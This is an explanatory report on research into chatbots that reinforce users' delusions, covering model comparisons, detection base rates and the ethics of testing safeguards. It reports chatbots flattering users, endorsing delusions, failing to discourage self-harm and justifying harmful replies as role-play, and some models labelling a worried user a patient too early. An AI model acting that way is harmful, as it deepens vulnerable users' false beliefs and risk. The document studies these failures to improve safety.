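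In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of distress from that of delusional framing, meaning messages that take a delusion for granted, so that any helpful answer seems to accept it. They based 30 fictional users on 40 published cases. These users believed that the chatbot was sentient, depended on it emotionally or thought they had received a spiritual revelation. A language model played them in 16-turn conversations, in which their distress rose from none to talk of harming themselves or others. For comparison, each user also had a matching conversation with the same distress but no delusion.

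The study covered 4,200 conversations with six models. In conversations framed around a delusion, fewer than 5% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion. The rate was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller models. Anyone can download and run these last four, which are open-weight models, so their makers can't add safeguards to copies already in use. In conversations without a delusion, the rate was below 6% for every model.

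Delusional framing also made some models less likely to point users towards help. OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, suggested help at least once in 66% of conversations with users who were distressed and talking about harm, but in only 22% when the same users were also deluded. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B became more likely to suggest help when users were deluded.

Simulated users may be easier to handle than real ones. *DelusionEval*, in which Moore and colleagues replayed real delusional conversations to newer models, found much larger differences between companies' best-known products. The table shows how often each model endorsed a delusion and how often it discouraged self-harm when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts.

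| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 did best on both measures, but it still failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of these replies, and in 41% when it could see 350 more of the earlier messages. Letting it reason for longer made no clear difference to delusional content. In its reasoning, another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, which suggests why more reasoning may not help.

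Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o endorsed delusions far less often in the replay, partly because the test uses only passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The replay also left out memory features and the company's instructions to the model, so real products could do worse than these figures suggest.

A single message can be enough to draw an inappropriate reply from a chatbot. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study by Elaine Shen and colleagues, who gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 similar but ordinary ones. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the ordinary ones. With GPT-5 Auto, they were about nine times as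 high. These ratios are large partly because chatbots rarely fail on ordinary prompts, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT failed, but they do suggest that the newer model was safer.

Delusions usually develop over a longer period than any of these tests cover. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The user first asks about online tracking, then notices adverts that match his conversations, and gradually comes to suspect a coordinated effort to influence him. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat this as a possible mental health problem.

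Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, when the user had mentioned little more than stress, a bad night and a worry about being watched through his devices. It also advised him to stop talking to it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 followed within a few days. Six models, including GPT-4o, took until day 21 or later. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. As the user got worse, those four explained less and comforted him more.

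The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues regard this as a failure, because the chatbot had become part of the user's delusion and kept presenting itself as his helper. It is less certain that a break is the right advice, since it might leave an isolated person with nobody to talk to. The script also stayed the same whatever the models said, whereas a real user might have responded to good advice on day 3 or stopped writing.

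Findings differ on which models are safe. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the eight in Au Yeung and colleagues' test, yet it went the whole month without recognising the delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the safest in Aquilina and colleagues' test, but it dismissed users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Sterna and colleagues also criticise it for treating a worried man as a patient too soon. A model can avoid confirming delusions by responding coldly to everyone who sounds odd, so a test should score both coldness and the confirming of delusions.

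### Assessing the user before replying

As a possible remedy, Aquilina and colleagues had the four open-weight models assess the user before replying. After each message from the user, the model answered a question about the user's state, such as how distressed they were. In some versions, it also wrote a recommendation on how to respond. The software added these notes to the model's instructions before the model wrote its reply.

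Assessing distress cut the odds of a reply that enabled more harm by 64% when users had no delusion. Under delusional framing, the estimated odds were almost the same with the assessment as without it (odds ratio 0.97). The assessment didn't reduce confirmation of delusions either.

The models detected the distress. In the last four turns, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in 88–99% of deluded users' messages and 94–100% of other users' messages. But detecting distress doesn't settle how a model should respond to the belief. If a user says that hurting herself serves a sacred purpose, a model can comfort her by calling the pain meaningful, which acknowledges her distress but also accepts the delusion.

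The longer a model had gone along with a user's delusional premises, the less often it suggested help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, models that accepted the user's premises suggested help slightly more often (+0.26), presumably because those premises were mostly true. Aquilina and colleagues call the accumulated acceptance "narrative debt". They did not manipulate it directly, so its effect on later replies remains a hypothesis.

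Assessing whether the user was deluded and then writing guidance for the reply worked best, and was the only method that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions under delusional framing. The assessment alone and a fixed set of safety instructions also appeared to reduce confirmation, but neither effect was statistically significant. Writing guidance without an assessment did not make the models suggest help more often. It seems that the models needed both the assessment and the guidance to change their behavior. Writing a neutral summary of the conversation appeared to make the replies worse, perhaps because the model restated the delusion before answering.

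Even the best method did not bring offers of help up to the level in the matching conversations. It also relied on models that were often bad at spotting delusions, with F1 scores from 0.33 to 0.87. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the model catches). OLMo-3-7B, which had the lowest score, missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not deluded.

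Qwen3-30B had the best score, 0.87, yet without the extra step it confirmed delusions in more than half of its replies, as did two other models. It could identify a delusion when asked but usually didn't use this ability unprompted. The extra step makes sense for such a model, whereas OLMo would mostly just write that nothing is wrong.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the simulated user reacted to each reply, so the conversations increasingly differed, and a method that did well early may have had easier messages to answer later. The fictional users also had no persecutory delusions, which most therapy trials deal with.

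### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that does well in a study can do badly in public, because delusions are much rarer among ordinary users. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a chatbot-reinforced delusion. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of affected users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it leaves 99% of unaffected users alone. Among a million users:

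- 1,000 are affected, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are unaffected, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,990.
- Of the 10,890 users it flags, 900 have a delusion, which is about 8%.

So the detector would raise 11 false alarms for every correct one and still miss 100 people. But in a study where half the users were deluded, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania would lower the share of correct flags to about 6%. The rate might be higher among heavy users. If it were one in 100, almost half of the flags would be correct.

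A second check on flagged users would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, 89% of the users flagged by both checks would really be deluded. In practice, both checks would probably flag a novelist drafting a story about surveillance. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, the share of correct flags would rise from 8% to just 14%.

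How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Locking an account or alerting a relative on an 8% chance would be indefensible. If the chatbot only stops praising the theory and asks how the user could check it, the other 92% of flagged users lose very little, and many might benefit. Companies could use a sensitive detector to adjust the tone of replies, and require much stronger evidence before doing anything a user would find intrusive.

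Another option is to monitor the chatbot instead of the user, as a Microsoft team did in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

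## How to test such interventions ethically

Researchers have tried most of the proposed safeguards only on simulated users or in short online experiments. Testing them on people who are losing touch with reality would answer the most important question, but a mistake would hurt those people most. Researchers can limit the risk by starting with tests in which a mistake harms nobody and involving people at greater risk only when the previous step has gone well.

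### Five stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | How often a chatbot confirms a delusion | Whether a person changes their mind | The improvement lasts through long conversations and in scripts the developers have never seen |
| Healthy volunteers, for under an hour | Whether people become less sure of false ideas | Whether this prevents a delusion | Confidence falls more for false ideas than for true ones |
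| Delusion-prone volunteers, for several weeks, with a clinician | Whether people use the training in everyday chats, and early signs of harm | Effects on rare outcomes, such as hospital admission | Conviction falls and distress doesn't rise |
| Patients, in addition to usual care | Whether delusions ease more than in a comparison group | Whether it prevents a first episode | The benefit lasts six months without extra serious harm |
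| Randomised roll-out on a platform | Whether fewer users come to harm | What happens in users' lives outside the chat | Harm falls and stays down |

The conditions in the last column are suggestions, and a research team should fix its own before it sees any results.

Simulations take few resources, and Chandra and colleagues used one to compare a change to the chatbot with a warning to the user. But most simulations are too short. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that newer tests tend to last five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They suggest checking short tests against much longer ones. They also warn that a fixed set of test prompts becomes less useful once companies train their models on it.

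Even a long transcript can't establish what a person believes, because two people can type much the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues also observe that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a useful design for experiments with healthy volunteers. Participants made a decision in a short task, either without any chat or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot differed from the ordinary one only in an instruction to help participants feel confident in whatever they were leaning towards. This design separates the effect of extra flattery from the effect of talking to any chatbot.

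A study could give half the volunteers a metacognitive lesson and half an unrelated one, then randomly assign each person an ordinary or a flattering chatbot. If flattery made untrained people 10 points more confident in a wrong answer and trained people only 6 points more confident, the lesson would have removed 40% of the effect. The experiment with warning labels could not measure this share.

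The chats in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* lasted four minutes at most, and someone who resists flattery that briefly may not resist it for a month. Delusion-prone volunteers could therefore take metacognitive training and then keep using their own chatbots for several weeks while a clinician checks on them. This would show whether they remember the training during everyday use, including late at night.

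A course meant only for people without a diagnosis could in principle skip the trial in patients. But a company that offers it to everyone will also reach people with psychosis, so it would be safer to find out beforehand how they react to it.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be how convinced people are of their own beliefs, rated from 0 to 100. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether talking to an AI weakens conspiracy beliefs, participants described a belief in their own words, an AI condensed it into one statement, and they rated how sure they were that it was true. One group gave the rating before explaining their reasons, which is a sensible precaution if arguing for a belief makes people surer of it. This group's statements were shorter, averaging 22 words instead of 32, but its members were no more likely to call them inaccurate. With delusion-prone people, a researcher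 should write the statement, because a polished AI summary could make the belief sound more credible.

Participants should rate distress separately, because it could rise as their conviction in a flattering belief falls.

Lower conviction is a benefit only if the belief is false. A course that taught people to doubt everything would also lower their conviction in false beliefs, but it might make them doubt their doctors too. Researchers should therefore include both statements they know to be true and statements they know to be false, and subtract average confidence in the false ones from average confidence in the true ones. Suppose average confidence starts at 80 for true statements and 60 for false ones, a gap of 20 points. After one course, the averages are 78 and 45, so the gap grows to 33. After another, they are 65 and 45, so the gap is still 20. If the study used only false statements,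 the two courses would appear equally good.

Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle measures accuracy directly, since each participant either finds the rule or doesn't.

In *Study protocol of a randomised clinical trial*, Lopez-Morinigo, González Ruiz-Ruano and colleagues (2020) plan a Madrid trial of metacognitive training. One of its two main outcomes is the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, a questionnaire on people's readiness to question their beliefs. They call the Spanish version's internal consistency of 0.60–0.68 acceptable, but values that low mean the answers contain a lot of noise. If the scale's reliability were 0.64, a true effect of 0.39 would look like 0.31, so the scale is better as a supporting measure.

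Researchers should take hours of use from the chatbot's logs, with the user's permission, because people may misremember. Hudon and Stip also want researchers to record use at night and emotional involvement, and to look for a safe level of use. Each study has to state its own threshold for heavy use, such as two hours a day on at least five days a week. Spending less time with a chatbot matters mainly if people sleep more or see more of their friends, so a study should also measure sleep and time with friends.

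Trials in patients should also count relapses. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues plan to record how long each patient goes before a hospital admission or a suicidal act. They include suicidal acts because of an old concern that better insight into one's illness can lead to hopelessness, although recent research on first-episode psychosis found no direct link.

### A fair comparison

A trial of training needs an active control, an alternative that takes as much time and gives participants as much attention. In a Madrid trial, control patients attend eight weekly support groups run by the same two therapists who lead the metacognitive training. Two other researchers check recordings to see whether the control patients accidentally received any of the training.

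In a trial with chatbot users, the comparison group could take a course of the same length on healthy eating. A course on sleep would be a tougher comparison, because better sleep might itself weaken a delusion.

The people who rate the delusions should not know which course each participant received. At the end, the research team can ask these raters to guess. If they are right much more than half the time, participants have probably revealed which course they took. Keeping raters unaware doesn't protect self-ratings, but paying participants for accuracy on statements known to be true or false would discourage answers given only to be polite.

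### How many people a trial needs

To compare two groups' averages, a trial needs roughly this many people per group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect (the "power") at the usual 80%.

For a rare event, such as a first psychotic episode, the number depends on the risk without training (p₁) and with it (p₂):

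n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If training halves the risk, this comes to about 47 / p₁.

| What the trial should be able to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An effect size of 0.39 | 105 |
| An effect size of 0.15 | 700 |
| A risk of 1 in 100 falling by half | 4,700 |
| A risk of 1 in 1,000 falling by half | 47,000 |
| A risk of 0.013% falling by half | 360,000 |

Metacognitive training has an average effect of 0.39 on overall psychotic symptoms, according to a review cited by Lamarca and colleagues. The 0.15 comes from the label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who recruited 700 people per group. The 0.013% is the Vanderbilt figure for chatbot-linked psychosis and indicates only the rough scale.

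In a trial with 360,000 people per group, about 47 cases would be expected without the training and 23 with it. If only half of those offered the training took it, the risk in that group would fall by a quarter instead of a half, and the trial would need about 1.7 million people per group.

Errors in detecting cases also make a safeguard's benefit harder to measure. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, and a company counts cases with a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of unaffected users. The false alarms would almost hide the benefit, so the trial would need about 840,000 people per group instead of 47,000. A safeguard might also stop users from mentioning a belief to the chatbot without making them any less sure of it, which would look like success in the detector's results.

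A university team that wants to test prevention will therefore have to study people at much higher risk or choose a more common outcome, such as a rise in conviction that lasts a month. Fewer such rises would be encouraging but would not prove that fewer people become ill. A trial that counts actual episodes would probably need help from a company such as OpenAI, which could recruit 720,000 participants from fewer than one in 1,000 of its weekly users.

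A trial in patients with chatbot-reinforced delusions is more realistic but would still be slow. Vanderbilt has recently identified about one case a month, so recruiting 210 patients in two years would take eight or nine centres of that size, even if every patient agreed.

Mistakes in sample-size calculations can leave a trial too small. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues state that 63 patients per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.33, but the formula gives 144. Sixty-three would be enough only for an effect of about 0.5. They plan to enrol 126 per group to allow for dropouts, but that would be too few even if nobody dropped out.

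### PERMEPSY as a model

In PERMEPSY, a current trial of personalised homework in metacognitive training, Lamarca and colleagues plan to recruit 51 patients with psychosis in each of five countries (Spain, Chile, France, Germany and Poland). All patients attend the same ten group sessions. Half of them get homework on the three areas, such as delusions, insight or self-esteem, where software predicts they will improve least. The exercises are of similar length and difficulty, so extra work shouldn't explain any difference.

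Patients discuss their homework only with their trainer, so they don't find out which group they are in. Independent psychologists, who also don't know which group each patient is in, assess them before the course, after it and six months later. Everyone then learns which group they were in and can do the other group's exercises.

Researchers could adapt this design by giving half of the patients the usual homework and the other half homework about chatbots, such as rereading a conversation to see who first suggested an idea. All patients would receive metacognitive training, and the trial would show whether the chatbot material adds anything. To test the training itself, researchers would need a comparison like the Madrid trial's support group.

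PERMEPSY may be too small for its purpose. Lamarca and colleagues calculated that 210 patients would give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and they aim for 252 to allow for dropouts. But the whole programme has an average effect of only 0.39 on overall symptoms, so better homework is unlikely to add 0.5. If it adds 0.15, 210 patients would give about a 20% chance of detecting it.

The researchers' main hypothesis is that the personalised version will do at least as well as the standard one. A trial this small could find no significant difference even if the personalised version were somewhat worse. They would need to state beforehand how much worse it could do and still count as equally good.

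A chatbot trial would also need different entry rules. PERMEPSY accepts only people with non-affective psychosis, which excludes those whose psychosis is caused by mania or depression. The Danish man who uploaded his diary to ChatGPT had a manic episode, so he could not have taken part. Researchers could admit such patients once their mood is stable. PERMEPSY also excludes people at high risk of suicide, which is a reasonable precaution but means its results won't show whether the training is safe for them.

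### Consent, and losing the capacity to give it

Many people with psychosis can decide whether to join a study, even when they are very ill. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, assessed 84 patients on psychiatric wards in London, three quarters of whom were legally detained. They used a structured interview to test whether each patient could understand the study, see how it applied to them, reason about it and express a choice. Of the patients, 51% had the capacity to consent to research, but only 31% had the capacity to decide about their own treatment.

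The share of patients able to consent to a trial of metacognitive training may be lower than 51%. That figure comes from patients deciding about a biobank, which stores blood or saliva for research and offers no treatment. Incapacity for that decision was most strongly associated with disorganised thinking, whereas incapacity to decide about treatment was most strongly associated with a lack of insight. Deciding whether to join a course about one's own false beliefs is more like deciding about treatment, so the share able to consent may be nearer 31%.

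Researchers should still test people's capacity to consent instead of assuming that they lack it. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research*, a review, argues that poor short-term memory predicts incapacity better than disorganised thinking does, and that researchers can help with memory problems. *CognIFied*, the plan for a trial with young adults in Nigeria who have had a first psychotic episode, has researchers ask people to explain the study in their own words before accepting their consent. Anyone too ill to decide can join once they are stable.

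Participants prone to delusions may also lose capacity during a study. Their consent is then generally no longer valid, according to the *Mental Capacity Act* page (updated May 2026) of the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England. Researchers can withdraw the person, or keep them in the study with special approval and after consulting someone who knows them, such as a relative. A university ethics committee can't give this approval. If people state in advance that they would want to continue, researchers should take this into account, but it doesn't count as consent.

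Withdrawing people who lose the capacity to consent protects them but can distort the results. If four people in the trained group became too ill to consent and the researchers destroyed their data, the training would look safer than it was. The HRA lets researchers keep data already collected if the participant specifically agreed to this beforehand. Researchers should ask for this permission at the start and report how many people they withdrew for loss of capacity.

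### Flattery, deception and debriefing

Giving healthy volunteers a sycophantic chatbot for a few minutes is acceptable if the researchers limit the risks and explain the deception afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to offer to skip sensitive topics, never to ask for identifying details, and to suggest actions only if the participant asked. At the end, they told participants that the chatbot had taken their side because of the experiment and had not really judged their behaviour.

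Researchers should not give delusion-prone volunteers a chatbot modified to be more sycophantic. A debriefing might not undo a false belief that the chatbot had strengthened, because it works only if people accept the correction, and delusions by definition persist despite contrary evidence. Learning that researchers had secretly set up a chatbot to mislead them might also confirm the suspicions of someone who was already suspicious. Volunteers would risk a psychotic episode for no personal benefit.

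Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, including levels of sycophancy, because nobody should assume that a setting is safe. They are right that the alternative is to leave millions of people using untested settings. But researchers could learn much of what these experiments would show without ever increasing sycophancy. They could randomly assign delusion-prone volunteers to keep the chatbot they already use or switch to a less sycophantic version. No volunteer would then face more sycophancy than usual, though the researchers would have to watch both groups for signs of harm. They would have to use simulations to estimate how much worse a more sycophantic chatbot would be.

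The proposed painting exercise, in which a chatbot secretly supports people's guesses, also involves deception. The trainer should tell delusion-prone people beforehand that the chatbot will agree with everything. They would lose the surprise but could still watch their own confidence rise.

### Finding participants without reading their chats

A company could find people at risk by scanning private conversations, but it would have to scan everyone's to find a few, and the contents can be very personal. Of the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, nine included pseudoscientific theories (such as faster-than-light travel), six described rituals, four involved users who believed they had supernatural powers, and three involved users who felt watched.

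Most of the people the scan flagged would not have a delusion, as with any detector of a rare condition. An invitation that mentioned the scan could alarm them, and might convince someone who already felt watched that they were right.

A fairer method is to select heavy users only by hours of use and show them all the same neutral invitation to fill in an optional questionnaire. Morrin and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask existing patients to donate transcripts and to let researchers link the transcripts to their health records. A secure system would store names separately and give researchers only the data they need.

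Both methods depend on volunteers, who may not be typical. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues expect people with poorer insight to be less likely to take part in their trial. Donated chats can also lack basic information. Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used, and only four participants gave details such as their age.

### Stopping rules and crisis cover

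An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to someone during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Trials of digital treatments often report such events poorly. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that only 6 of 23 trials described them in the paper with the main results.

Allan, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis*, gathered 593 reports of adverse events from 18 evaluations of digital tools. The trial teams linked only 29 of these (4.9%) to the tool or the trial. This is reassuring, but the teams were judging their own work. Allan and colleagues couldn't tell which events happened in control groups, so they couldn't check whether people using the tools had more of them. In a few cases, the tools were linked to worse mood or psychosis.

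Before a study begins, researchers should decide what counts as an adverse event, what makes it serious, how to judge whether the study caused it and which harms to expect, as Eisner, Richardson and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis*. Independent experts should oversee the judgements about cause. Teams may want to count crisis care, self-harm or contact with the police as serious, even if the standard definition leaves them out. A study of chatbot users could add stopping medication on a chatbot's advice, cutting off family and spending large sums on a supposed discovery.

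*Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management* describes a trial of an app that helps people with mental disorders manage their weight. The trial has unusually concrete stopping rules: participants stop using the app if their psychiatric symptoms rise by more than 20% or if they develop a delusion about technology. If they weigh themselves more than three times a day, or suddenly stop recording after heavy use, someone checks on them immediately.

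In a chatbot study, the equivalent warning signs might be chatting all night or suddenly stopping. In the weight trial, a safety officer reviews the usage data once a month. That would be too slow for someone like Ms. A, the medical professional who was in hospital within days of losing sleep, so a chatbot study would need automatic alerts every morning. It should also check symptoms after every session, as PERMEPSY does, because one study found that symptoms rose after the modules on mood and self-esteem.

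An independent committee should also be able to stop the whole trial. Suppose 15 people get seriously worse, 12 in the trained group and 3 in an equally large comparison group. If the training made no difference, the chance of 12 or more of the 15 being in the trained group would be less than 2%. The committee should probably pause the trial, even if it would want stronger evidence before declaring a benefit.

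A clinician has to be available whenever participants might need one, which for heavy chatbot users includes the middle of the night. The team also needs to know where each participant is and whom to call in an emergency. This rules out anonymous online studies for delusion-prone people, even though anonymity would protect their privacy better.

### Experiments on a company's own users

Supporters of platform experiments can argue that companies already change their chatbots for millions of people at once. If everyone gets a new version together, nobody can tell whether a later fall in harm came from that version or from something else, such as news coverage of chatbot delusions. Giving the new version to a random half of users first would show its effect and expose fewer people if it turned out to be harmful.

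Opponents can reply that most of these users would not know they were in an experiment, and that some would be psychotic, suicidal or under 18. No company could interview all of them to check their capacity to consent. Companies also have a financial conflict of interest, since people tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and an effective safeguard might therefore reduce use. A company that runs and analyses its own trial could switch to a more favourable outcome measure or leave a bad result unpublished.

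The objections are strong enough to rule out secret experiments and experiments that make a chatbot less safe just to study the effects. They are weaker when every version tested is expected to be at least as safe as the current one, and users are clearly told about the experiment and can easily opt out. An outside ethics committee should approve the experiment, and independent researchers should hold the data and be free to publish them. The label experiment met some of these standards. The researchers registered their plans in advance, had approval from a Stanford ethics board and made their anonymised data public. They also disclosed that three of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

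The control group in a roll-out would go without the new safeguard at first. This is acceptable while nobody knows whether the safeguard works, because safeguards can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbots often end a conversation abruptly when someone mentions suicide, although research on psychotherapy links sudden endings to worse outcomes. But existing protections, such as directing suicidal users to a crisis line, should stay on for everyone.

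The company could also introduce the safeguard in steps, randomly choosing which users get it in the first month, which in the second and so on until everyone has it. The weight-management trial uses this design, called a stepped wedge. If early results showed a clear benefit, the company should give the safeguard to everyone immediately.

Monitoring should continue after that. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, an ethical code for medical research, calls for continual evaluation of even well-proven treatments. Hudon and Stip propose a reporting system for psychiatric harm linked to AI, modelled on how regulators track drug side effects. It could pick up harms too rare for any trial to detect.

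### Rules on AI mental health products

Regulation of AI mental health products is still unsettled in the United States. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) published a discussion paper, not a rule, on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency asks for views on how to assess risk, what evidence to require before a product goes on sale and how to monitor it afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

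The FDA's proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By these criteria, a fixed video lesson about sycophancy would carry little risk, while a chatbot that helped a deluded user test a belief with no clinician involved would rank high on both.

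The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the framework but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. An app that claims to treat delusions might then need FDA authorisation, while a general chatbot that strengthens them might not, because its maker doesn't sell it as a treatment.

As of late September 2026, the FDA had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The count comes from *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website.

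Researchers can follow medical-device standards before regulators require it. Eisner and colleagues compared the safety procedures of 15 studies of digital tools for psychosis. Only one, EMPOWER, had registered its tool as a medical device in advance, and it collected more safety information than the others. The PERMEPSY team is already working towards certification for its prediction software.
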